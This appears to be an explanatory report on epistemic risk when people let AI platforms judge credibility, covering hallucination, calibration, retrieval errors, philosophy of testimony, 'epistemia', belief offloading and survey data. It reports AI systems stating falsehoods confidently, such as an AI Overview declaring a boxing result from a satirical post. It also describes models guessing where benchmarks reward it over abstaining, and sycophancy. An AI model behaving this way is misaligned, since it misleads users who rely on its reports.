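# Epistemic risk from AI platforms: how relying on language models to judge credibility affects what people accept as true

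## What it means to let a language model judge what is true

Epistemic risk from AI platforms is the chance that people who rely on AI for information, and to judge what to believe, end up with worse beliefs or a weaker ability to form good ones. An AI platform here means a service that uses a language model to answer questions in prose, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the AI Overview that Google places above its search results. People use these services to find information, as they would use a search engine, but also to ask whether a news story is true, a study is sound, or a website deserves trust. Someone who lets the system settle such a question is delegating credibility assessment, the task of deciding how much trust a source or claim deserves.

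*The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 statement from Sapienza University about experiments on six models, warned that people, especially younger ones, now delegate judgement as well as the search for information. The Sapienza group calls the result epistemia, an illusion of knowledge that arises when people accept plausible answers without checking them.

### How a language model produces an answer

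A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) stresses that nothing in the procedure separates a true continuation from a false one, since both are drawn from the same distribution.

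Pretraining makes a language model's wording more reliable than its facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to what a model can learn from patterns. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the training text. But a little-known person's birthday follows no rule, so a model cannot infer it if it appeared in its training text once or never. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

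They also prove a lower bound on such errors, which holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Take a base model (one that has had only pretraining) and use its probabilities to sort statements into valid and erroneous, on a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Then:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_IIV is the share of the test statements that it sorts wrongly ("IIV" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. For birthdays the last two terms are small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. So a model that cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones will also generate wrong dates. A related result implies, as a rule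 of thumb, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

None of this makes falsehoods unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know". They also cite research in which a model's internal activity carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. A finished model may therefore hold information about its own reliability, even though Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the training procedure does not check for truth.

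Whether that information reaches the user depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its later training, but visibly less so afterwards.

In one part of that later training, or post-training, people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Kalai and colleagues credit this method with reducing errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But a rater can notice that an answer sounds complete and confident without being able to check its facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The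 GPT-4 result fits that argument, though it concerns one older model and one type of question.

Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

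Many platforms also use retrieval, in which the system searches the web and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes how AI Mode, the conversational version of its search, runs several related searches at once and combines the results. Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support. Retrieval helps with the birthday problem because the model no longer has to supply the date from training, but it also makes the answer depend on which pages the system finds and how it reads them. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, entered the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" some hours before the two men were due to box. The AI Overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources, but the only one that supported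 the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

The wording of that answer gave a reader little reason for suspicion. People tend to take fluency, how easily a text is read and processed, as a sign of truth. In human writing, fluency may be some evidence of care or knowledge, but a language model's prose is about equally fluent whether a claim came from a thousand documents or from none.

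Retrieval also seems to remove some of the words that signal uncertainty. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These made up 2.5% of the words from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without search and 1.5% with it. In Google's AI Overviews, the figure was 1.0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that confident language persists while hedging falls, but in their counts words of certainty also fall, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews. The safer reading is that search-based answers contain fewer expressions of both doubt and certainty. Fewer hedges are appropriate when the retrieved pages settle the question, but word counts don't show how often they did.

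### From a ranked list to a single answer

A conventional search engine ranks documents and leaves the user to open, compare and judge them, while an AI platform returns a single text. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) identifies three changes. The answer can draw on what the model learned in training as well as on web pages, it can combine tens of sources when a results page typically lists ten, and it merges those sources instead of showing a separate snippet for each.

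Search engine users don't weigh the whole web for themselves either. Search engines judge what deserves attention when they rank results, and Grossman and colleagues cite a finding that over 97% of clicks go to the first page. It is also not new for two services to offer different sources. Across the 11,500 test queries that Grossman and colleagues used, collected mostly in December 2025, only 18% of the sources that either Google's ordinary results or its AI Overview returned for a query appeared in both. But Google's and Bing's ordinary results overlapped even less in a smaller comparison.

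The larger change is that the system now draws the conclusion for the reader. Google placed an AI Overview above the ordinary links for 51.5% of the representative real-user queries. On a set of debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, 33.4% of the overviews opened with a yes or a no. The figure for Gemini, Google's chatbot model, was 5.6%, so these yes-or-no openings seem to depend on design at least as much as on the general properties of language models.

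Suppose someone has found a page of medical advice and wants to know: is this health site reliable?

| Decision | With a search engine | With an AI platform |
|---|---|---|
| What "reliable" means | The user settles it while reading: accurate, up to date, free of a seller's influence | The answer applies some standard, stated or unstated |
| Which searches to run | The user types a query and rewords it | The system writes its own queries |
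| Which pages to read | The engine ranks; the user picks from the list | The system picks |
| How much each page counts | The user sets the site's description of itself against what outsiders write | The model combines them |
| What to do about conflict | The user sees that two pages disagree | The model may report the disagreement or omit it |
| When to stop looking | The user stops when satisfied | The system stops when the answer is complete |
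| The verdict | The user reaches it | The model supplies it |

Users of an AI platform decide only whether to believe its verdict, unless they open the links and make the other decisions themselves. Few seem to do so. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits.

Users' ability to take those decisions back depends on page layout, which Google keeps changing. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the overviews off, though a "Web" filter will show links alone. Since May 2026, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, users worldwide can continue from an overview to a conversation in AI Mode. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, found that desktop searches for definitions had begun to open with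 a fully expanded overview, which often filled the browser window and pushed the linked results out of view. In October, however, Google moved to make links more prominent. Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*, reported that links would appear higher up in AI answers more often, and Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, promised more context about sources.

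### Taking someone's word for it

People routinely rely on others to check what is true. Most of what they know about history, medicine or distant countries comes from what other people said or wrote, which philosophers call testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that the main schools agree on its importance but disagree about how and when it gives knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two positions. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, since otherwise it would be reasonable to believe any anonymous blogger. Their opponents hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have grounds for doubt. They argue that if positive reasons were required, a traveller could not accept directions from a passer-by, and a three-year-old could not learn from a parent.

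A user of an AI platform can leave that dispute open, because evidence about the speaker matters on either view. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

People commonly judge a source first by its track record. If a friend has reported sports results correctly for years, they have good reason to believe her about last night's game. But reliability varies by subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend may be an excellent source on her own taste in music and a poor one on politics. An AI platform answers questions on every subject in much the same voice. Several good recipes from it are weak evidence that it will be right about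 drug interactions, and users often never learn which of its answers were wrong.

Accountability also gives doctors and newspapers a reason to take care, since a doctor can lose a licence and a newspaper may have to print a correction. Platforms offer answers on different terms. Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place.

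Readers can also look for independent confirmation. Goldman's example is a juror who must choose between two eyewitnesses and asks other people whether each was really at the scene. A list of citations under an AI answer looks like such confirmation, but the several citations for the boxing result all traced back to one source. Asking a second platform may not help either, if it retrieves the same page.

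Despite these differences, people seem to treat chatbot answers much as they treat a person's word. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people do this by default in ordinary conversation and that chatbots' design encourages it through first-person phrasing, apologies and corrections. Its evidence is introspection and visible habits, such as arguing with a chatbot or quoting it in a discussion, so the claim is plausible but unmeasured.

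Whether people are wrong to let a language model judge what is true depends on what makes a source worth trusting. On Quattrociocchi and colleagues' account, a language model is like the blindfolded man, describing traffic it cannot see. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, replies in effect that a system need not understand the truth so long as it reliably tracks it. The paper would base trust on demonstrated competence, on whether others can show an output to be false, and on conduct such as honesty about uncertainty. If the blindfolded man named ninety-nine cars in a hundred correctly, a listener who had kept count would have good reason to believe him. Similarly, if a platform judged health sites better than its users could, relying on it would leave them with truer beliefs. The sensible aim is therefore appropriate reliance,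 which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### The four links

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's or a society's ability to form true, well-supported beliefs, and epistemic risk is the chance of that harm weighed with its size. For the risk from AI platforms to be real, four things must hold:

1. People delegate judgement to the platform, and do not merely fetch information from it.
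2. The model's judgement is flawed, or nothing adequate supports it.
3. People accept the judgement.
4. Their beliefs or abilities change for the worse as a result.

People can end up with false beliefs this way even when no one intends to mislead them. In the boxing case, a satirist made a joke, an automated system summarised it, and a searcher could have believed the false summary. Disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread in order to deceive, can also enter the chain at the second link if a platform repeats it.

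Each link needs its own evidence. The Sapienza statement asserts the first, that people are delegating judgement, while the experiments it describes compare models with human evaluators, which is evidence about the second. A high error rate does no harm where users ignore the errors. The fourth link also needs a comparison with what people would otherwise have believed, since some would have reached the same wrong conclusion unaided. This link can also hold when the verdicts are mostly right, because someone who stops assessing sources may lose the skill. Marchal and colleagues include this risk, which they call cognitive deskilling, in their list.

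Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose 1,000 people look into a source and 400 of them ask a model for a verdict. If the model gets 10% of those verdicts wrong and people accept 80% of the wrong ones, 32 people leave with a false verdict. Those 32 have to be weighed against the people whom a correct verdict saved from a mistake. This calculation treats the links as independent, which they probably are not. People have most reason to ask for a verdict on matters they cannot check themselves, and some of those will be obscure facts of the kind models learn worst. An error rate averaged over all questions could therefore understate the error rate on the questions people delegate.

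## Deciding what counts as epistemic harm

Someone who relies on an AI platform may, for example, learn more about vaccines but become less able to judge a vaccine website without help. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which changes count as harm. The table lists six candidates and the evidence needed to establish each.

| Candidate harm | What would show it |
|---|---|
| False belief | Platform users hold more false beliefs on a matter than similar people who searched or asked someone |
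| Unwarranted confidence | Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by more than it does among similar people without the platform |
| True belief held without reasons | They are right but cannot say what supports the belief, or keep it after the support has gone |
| Lost willingness to suspend judgement | They pick an answer to questions that the evidence leaves open, where others say they don't know |
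| Lost skill | After months of use they assess sources worse unaided than they once did, and non-users show no such decline |
| Narrowed range of views | Beliefs or sources vary less across many users, even if each user is well informed |

False belief and unwarranted confidence are easy to justify counting as harms. Confidence can matter more than the error, since a person who doubts a false answer may still check it. To test whether people have stopped suspending judgement, a researcher needs open questions, such as whether two herbal remedies interact when nobody has run a trial. A user who accepts a "yes" to such a question has made a mistake even if later research confirms the answer.

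Lost skill is harder to establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools performed worse on critical thinking, and cognitive offloading (handing mental work to an outside aid) statistically linked the two. People who find critical thinking difficult may also turn to AI more often, so the association doesn't show which came first. Not every lost skill is a harm, either. Few people regret being slow at long division, but they still need to assess sources whenever a platform is wrong or someone has manipulated it.

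People disagree about whether holding a true belief without reasons counts as epistemic harm. Most people who believe that the Earth orbits the Sun could not give the evidence for it, and few would call them harmed. Yet Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc base their account of epistemia on something close to this kind of belief.

### The epistemia argument

Their argument starts from the way a model writes. Picture every token in the model's vocabulary as a point on a graph, with arrows running from each point to the others. Each new token, wₜ₊₁, is a step along one arrow, drawn from the model's probabilities given the text so far:

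wₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | w₁, …, wₜ)

An answer is a random walk along the arrows. Developers can change the sampling, for instance by lowering the "temperature", which makes likely tokens even more likely. On this account, such changes alter how probable each path is but don't add a test of truth. Common phrases and familiar framings have most of the probability, so a model keeps repeating them, and a reader can mistake the repetition for a settled belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that larger models refine the probabilities, which improves fluency and coherence, but still produce text by the same kind of process.

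They next divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a model's processing. At every stage they find what they call a fault line, a point where the two processes differ even if their outputs look alike.

| Fault line | Human judgement | A language model, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begins with perception and social contact | Begins with text, and may miss the threat in "say that again and see what happens" |
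| Parsing | Takes in a situation as a whole | Cuts a string into tokens, sometimes at misleading places |
| Experience | Draws on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draws on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Has goals and emotions that give a question its importance | Has no aims of its own |
| Causality | Reasons about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Relies on correlations |
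| Metacognition | Monitors uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Cannot monitor it and must produce an output |
| Value | Commits a person who answers for mistakes | Predicts words, with nothing at stake |

In the last step, users tend to take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. The result is epistemia, a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation", so users have an answer without having done the work of judging it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this condition doesn't depend on error rates and persists when answers are accurate, because the core harm is that users stop evaluating them. They add that epistemia grows as models improve, since more persuasive answers make checking feel less necessary.

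They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. They argue that automation bias presupposes a system that could in principle deserve trust, whereas a language model cannot form, hold or revise beliefs. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because an autopilot has no beliefs either, and we can still tell from its record whether pilots trust it too much or too little.

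Accounts of epistemia are also inconsistent about where the problem lies. The paper describes it as a product of how these systems are built, not a "psychological quirk". In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. If the flaw is in people's interpretation, only studies of users can show how common epistemia is. If it is in the system, every fluent answer creates epistemia, and the count of harms will be enormous whatever users do.

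### What the random walk leaves out

The graph is a fair description of the output, but it explains little about how the model arrives at the probabilities. The same kind of graph would also describe a program that did correct arithmetic and then printed the digits one at a time. The model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far, not only on the last word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts a thousand tokens long is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. No model could store a separate set of arrows for each text, so it has to compute them, and what that computation involves is an open question.

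Gilestro notes in *The Mimicry Trap* that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, takes up about 140 gigabytes, some 30 to 100 times less than its training text. The model must therefore have extracted general patterns from that text. Gilestro also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, although nobody had given it those positions, because it had learned to represent the board in order to predict the next move.

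Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board position, while written claims about the world are often false or contradictory. Still, the experiment shows that next-token prediction doesn't rule out a representation of what the tokens are about. Researchers have to test whether a model has one for a given subject.

Some of the fault lines also separate a model from an expert more than from an ordinary user. Like a model, someone who looks up an unfamiliar health site starts with text and has no clinical experience to draw on, and they may also badly want the advertised cure to work.

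### Deferring to a reliable source

According to reliabilism, the theory of justification that Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. The believer need not know how the process works. This explains why a parent who relies on a thermometer is not being careless, even though the thermometer has no understanding of fever. On this theory, belief in the verdicts of a platform with a good record is justified too.

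*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives the concept of epistemia its best philosophical support. Hila accepts that knowledge requires reliable processes but holds that they are not sufficient, because reflective knowledge also requires a grasp of the reasons. For example, one person may accept that infinities come in different sizes because mathematicians have proved it, while another may follow the proof. Only the second can justify the belief, defend it or notice if a step in the proof fails.

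Nobody can do this for most of what they believe, as Hila concedes. Commuters can cross a bridge without checking the engineering because engineers have checked it. People therefore have a duty to understand matters within their own field, and a lighter duty elsewhere to watch whether their sources remain dependable. This gives a usable way to judge whether holding a true belief without reasons is a harm. A patient who takes a platform's word about a health site has lost little if the verdict is sound. A medical librarian who does the same has failed at the job, because patients who rely on her list assume she has checked the sites on it.

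Hila describes language models as transmitting what people have already reasoned through, but a platform asked about an obscure website may produce a verdict that no person has reached. That verdict has no equivalent of the engineer in the bridge comparison, so the case for deferring to it depends entirely on how often the platform is right about sites of that kind.

### Whether the process matters if the results match

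Gilestro thinks critics hold AI to a double standard. In the Sapienza group's own test on news outlets, models matched expert ratings far better than lay participants did, yet the researchers described the models' success as simulated judgement. Gilestro argues that people give credit to an experienced doctor who recognises a disease at a glance and cannot fully explain how, so they should give the same credit to a model that reaches correct verdicts by learned association. Gilestro adds that if critics would dismiss any reasons a model gave as imitation, no evidence could count against their view.

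The charge of a double standard is only partly fair. Examiners ask students to show their working, and judges publish reasons, because a correct result doesn't show how well the person will do on the next case. A machine's process matters for the same reason. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) draws on philosophers who ask whether a belief would still match the truth if circumstances were somewhat different. Suppose a model rates health sites by their tone and layout. It will agree with experts as long as bad sites are badly written, but it will fail when a seller of fake cures copies a hospital's style. A model that checked the sites' claims against medical evidence would score the same today, but it would do better once such copies appeared.

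A difference in process is therefore a reason to test harder cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose such tests, which would check whether a system declines to answer when it should, how it handles uncertainty, whether its conclusions follow causes, and whether it still performs well when familiar correlations no longer hold. These are good tests, but they fit poorly with the claim that epistemia persists even in accurate and calibrated systems. If a model could pass all of them and still produce the harm, they don't measure that harm.

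### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

Researchers have tested metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking, more directly than any of the other six fault lines. The epistemia paper states that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely" and treats a phrase such as "I'm not sure" as mere wording. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found studies on both sides. They separate calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

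Some models do well when a researcher asks them to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a stated probability of 90%, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

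Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of the one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question. Fifty of the questions could only be answered by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. The models tended to lower their stated probabilities to 25% on these questions, which suggests they can register ignorance at least some of the time. But five of the 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, scored worse than they would have by guessing and admitting it. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, and stated probabilities may partly reflect how the researchers worded the request.

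In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering models from six labs, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. None declined to answer, but the scoring did not reward declining. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested reasoning models on four datasets and gave them the option to abstain. In all 16 pairings of model and dataset, they abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. This contradicts the claim that a model must always answer. However, the models' stated confidence followed their commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

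*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that models' stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy at first, and that further training substantially improved these confidence estimates in all ten models tested. After training, confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

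When a language model gives the same answer however a question is worded, that suggests the answer is right but doesn't guarantee it. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person. The 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when every wording produced the same date. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave the same date every time for 20 people, but the date was right for only one of them.

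It is also unclear whether a model's estimates of its own ability reflect anything specific to that model. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the model's own. This supports the epistemia account of self-knowledge. The estimate may still be useful to a user, because a warning that a question is hard helps anyone who would find it hard.

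A separate line of research trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity as it processes them. If one direction in that activity separates the two, researchers call it a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and left open whether the models use them when they answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for recalled facts. They failed when judging a statement required working out intermediate results, as assessing a source usually does.

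Even when a model has an internal signal that it should not answer, that signal may not reach the user. *TRAPSBench* (2026), whose subtitle describes models that "encode but fail to express" restraint, tested systems that answer questions about video. In 87% to 99% of the cases where they answered an unanswerable question, they described something that was not in the video. Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised one Gemini model's rate of correct abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points, but reducing a newer Gemini model's reasoning barely changed its calibration.

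"Entirely" is therefore wrong. Many models contain usable information about their own likely errors, though its quality varies by model and subject, and their ordinary prose answers often omit it. This omission is a serious defect for anyone who relies on the verdict, but it isn't inherent to language models, and developers can measure it and train models to avoid it.

### Answers that carry their own check

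In some fields, users don't need to trust the model at all. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a formally written proof against fixed rules. Gilestro cites Feng and colleagues (2026), who gave 700 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list to a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Mathematicians verified its solutions to five of them, and one solution was later written out and checked in Lean. Lean rejects an invalid proof however fluent it is, so plausibility can't replace evaluation. The solutions also count against Hila's view, from 2024, that models only pass on knowledge that people have already justified.

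Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem. Someone who accepts the theorem because Lean passed it also lacks reflective knowledge in Hila's sense. But their belief is about as secure as a belief can be, and the proof remains available to anyone who wants to understand it. If the term "epistemia" covers this case too, it no longer describes what most people would call harm.

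Nothing comparable exists for judging whether a health site is reliable. Partial substitutes include a quotation with a link to the exact passage, or a sum that the platform runs as code. These help only if someone checks them, and only to the extent that checking takes less effort than finding the answer from scratch. In the boxing case described earlier, one look at the cited Facebook page would have been enough.

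### The best reply

Quattrociocchi answers the comparison with doctors in Scientific American by asking readers to imagine learning that their doctor has never touched a body and has only read millions of patient reports, picking up how a diagnosis usually sounds. He writes that the explanations would be as polished as before, but something essential would dissolve. Most people would probably feel that. But if this doctor's patients recovered more often than other doctors' patients, it is not obvious that the feeling should decide whom to consult.

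The paper's remarks on governance offer a better reply. They warn that a single interface could displace peer review, second opinions and adversarial scrutiny. Medicine is reliable partly because mistakes come to light when patients fail to recover, colleagues object or boards investigate. If the people who used to object start accepting the platform's answer, mistakes will go uncorrected for longer, and a platform that learns from what people write will learn from worse material. On this account, even accurate answers can do harm by weakening the means of catching later errors. Gilestro's objections don't apply to this argument, because it makes no claim about whether models really understand. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) likewise separates the question of whether models are "really" epistemic agents from whether their conduct serves inquiry.

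The drawback of this reply is that it turns a conceptual claim into a forecast that there will be fewer second opinions, fewer corrections and slower discovery of errors where people rely heavily on AI. The fault lines alone are not enough to establish that any of this is happening.

### Belief offloading and the three systemic mechanisms

Two other accounts look for harm elsewhere. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, are concerned with how a belief comes to depend on an outside system. They set three conditions:

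1. Dependence: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the system's output.
2. Action: the person reasons or acts as though the belief were true.
3. Persistence: later reasoning and behaviour stay in line with the original output.

In the main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain, and the newcomer starts shopping there regularly and gradually comes to identify with its customers. A friend later points out that the cheaper Aldi would have suited the newcomer's values better. Had the chatbot listed shops with their prices and quality and left the choice open, the newcomer would have offloaded only the search and formed their own belief about where to shop.

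Their definition is unclear about whether persistence is required. They first state that an event counts as belief offloading if and only if all three conditions hold, but later say that dependence and action may be enough, with persistence marking the point at which the belief stabilises. A researcher has to choose between these versions, because a single session can test dependence and action, while testing persistence requires a follow-up. They also use "delegation" differently from this report, reserving it for cases where the user outsources the inquiry but keeps the final decision.

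None of the conditions for belief offloading depends on whether the belief is true. Guingrich and colleagues would still worry about ownership of a true belief, since someone may hold it without being able to explain why in their own words. But the definition is broad. The outside resource can be a person or an institution, so a patient who quits smoking on a doctor's advice and never starts again meets all three conditions. Belief offloading is better understood as a form of dependence that can be good or bad than as a harm in itself.

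*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) examines humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. It identifies three ways this capacity can decline. The first is persuasion and manipulation, through deliberate misuse or unintended effects such as sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The second is cognitive offloading, which may weaken people's abilities. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. The paper argues that the three probably amplify one another. For instance, people who have stopped reasoning through a subject may be easier to persuade. Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default, so their framework allows for benefits, which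 epistemia doesn't.

### One verdict under three accounts

Suppose a man with high blood pressure finds a website that recommends eating less salt. He asks an AI platform whether the site is reliable, and it correctly answers yes in two fluent paragraphs. He believes the answer without opening a link. The table shows four versions of what happens next.

| Version | Epistemia | Belief offloading | Yang and colleagues |
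|---|---|---|---|
| He forgets the site within the hour | Harm, as soon as he accepts the answer | Dependence only, so it doesn't qualify | Negligible |
| He cuts down on salt and still consults the site six months later | The same harm | All three conditions hold | Offloading, which matters if it weakens many people's abilities |
| He asks only who runs and funds the site, and decides for himself | Much reduced, because he does the evaluating | None, because he keeps the decision | Slight |
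| The site is bad, its owner has used AI to flood the web with praise for it, and the platform wrongly says yes; he follows it for six months | The same harm as with a correct answer | All three conditions hold | Manipulation, and a feedback loop if other systems repeat the verdict |

The accounts differ most on the man who forgets. He believed something true for an hour and did nothing with it, and he counts as harmed only under epistemia. The accounts also differ on the two six-month cases. In one he has a true belief about a sound website, and in the other he has a false belief that could affect his health. Epistemia and belief offloading classify both cases the same way, while Yang and colleagues' framework separates them by their causes.

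In both cases, he offloads the verdict on the site to the model and then accepts dozens of other claims from the site. Guingrich and colleagues call this non-basic offloading, where one offloaded belief leads to others. He therefore picks up sound advice if the verdict is correct and many errors if it is wrong.

When measuring harm, it makes sense to record epistemia and belief offloading as exposure, much as a health study counts the people who drink from a well before counting those who fell ill. Exposure shows how many people a wrong verdict would reach. Harm requires one of the outcomes listed at the start, and a true belief held without reasons belongs among them when other people are relying on the believer to have checked it.

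## Finding out who hands over judgement, with younger users in particular

Researchers can find out how often people delegate judgement by surveying them, reading their conversations with a chatbot, or recording what they do after they get an answer.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Who uses AI platforms, and what they say they use them for | Requests people forget, don't notice or prefer not to admit |
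| Conversation logs | The exact words people type, in very large numbers | What users believed before and afterwards, and often who they are |
| Observed behaviour | Whether people opened a source, searched again or acted on the answer | Why they did so, and what they concluded |

Surveys and logs supply most of the published figures, and few of them separate a request for facts from a request for a verdict.

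### Telling a request for facts from a request for a verdict

Asking who funds a health site is a request for evidence, while asking whether it is reliable is a request for a verdict. Many requests are harder to classify, as these invented examples show.

| Request | What the user probably wants |
|---|---|
| "When did this study come out?" | A fact |
| "What have other doctors said about this study?" | Evidence to weigh |
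| "Is this study any good?" | A verdict |
| "Does turmeric cure arthritis?" | A fact, or a verdict if the user has just read an article claiming that it does |
| "Is this true??" under a politician's post | A verdict, or a laugh at the politician's expense |

Analysts can settle most doubtful cases by checking whether the user had already seen a particular claim or source and whether they asked if they should believe it. An analyst who sees only the typed message often can't tell what the user had seen before, so logs that include the preceding conversation are much more useful than isolated messages. A clear request for a verdict is not in itself delegation, because the user may go on to compare the answer with two newspapers. A count of requests doesn't distinguish that user from one who stops at the first reply.

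Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, made a similar distinction using real messages. Grok is the chatbot on the social network X, and users can bring it into any public thread by tagging it. The researchers sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and had a language model, Google's Gemma 3, assign each request to one of nine purposes. Information requests, such as where a surname comes from, made up 36.6%. Verification requests, such as "Is this true?", made up 17.8%. The debate category, at 12.5%, includes both requests for supporting arguments and questions such as "Who is right?", which also ask for a verdict. People therefore wanted a verdict in between 18% and 30% of exchanges, depending on how many of the debate requests count.

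Two research assistants labelled 500 of the exchanges by hand. Their agreement about what the user wanted was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Careful readers disagree fairly often about this even with the whole thread in front of them, so small differences between such percentages mean little.

### What surveys show for adults of all ages

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. It found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Around four in ten search for information with them, and a quarter or fewer seek medical advice. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, and another one in ten aren't sure whether they do. This uncertainty limits every survey of the subject, since people can't report relying on a system they haven't noticed.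 "Searching for information" is also a broad category, covering both looking up a date and asking whether a rumour is true.

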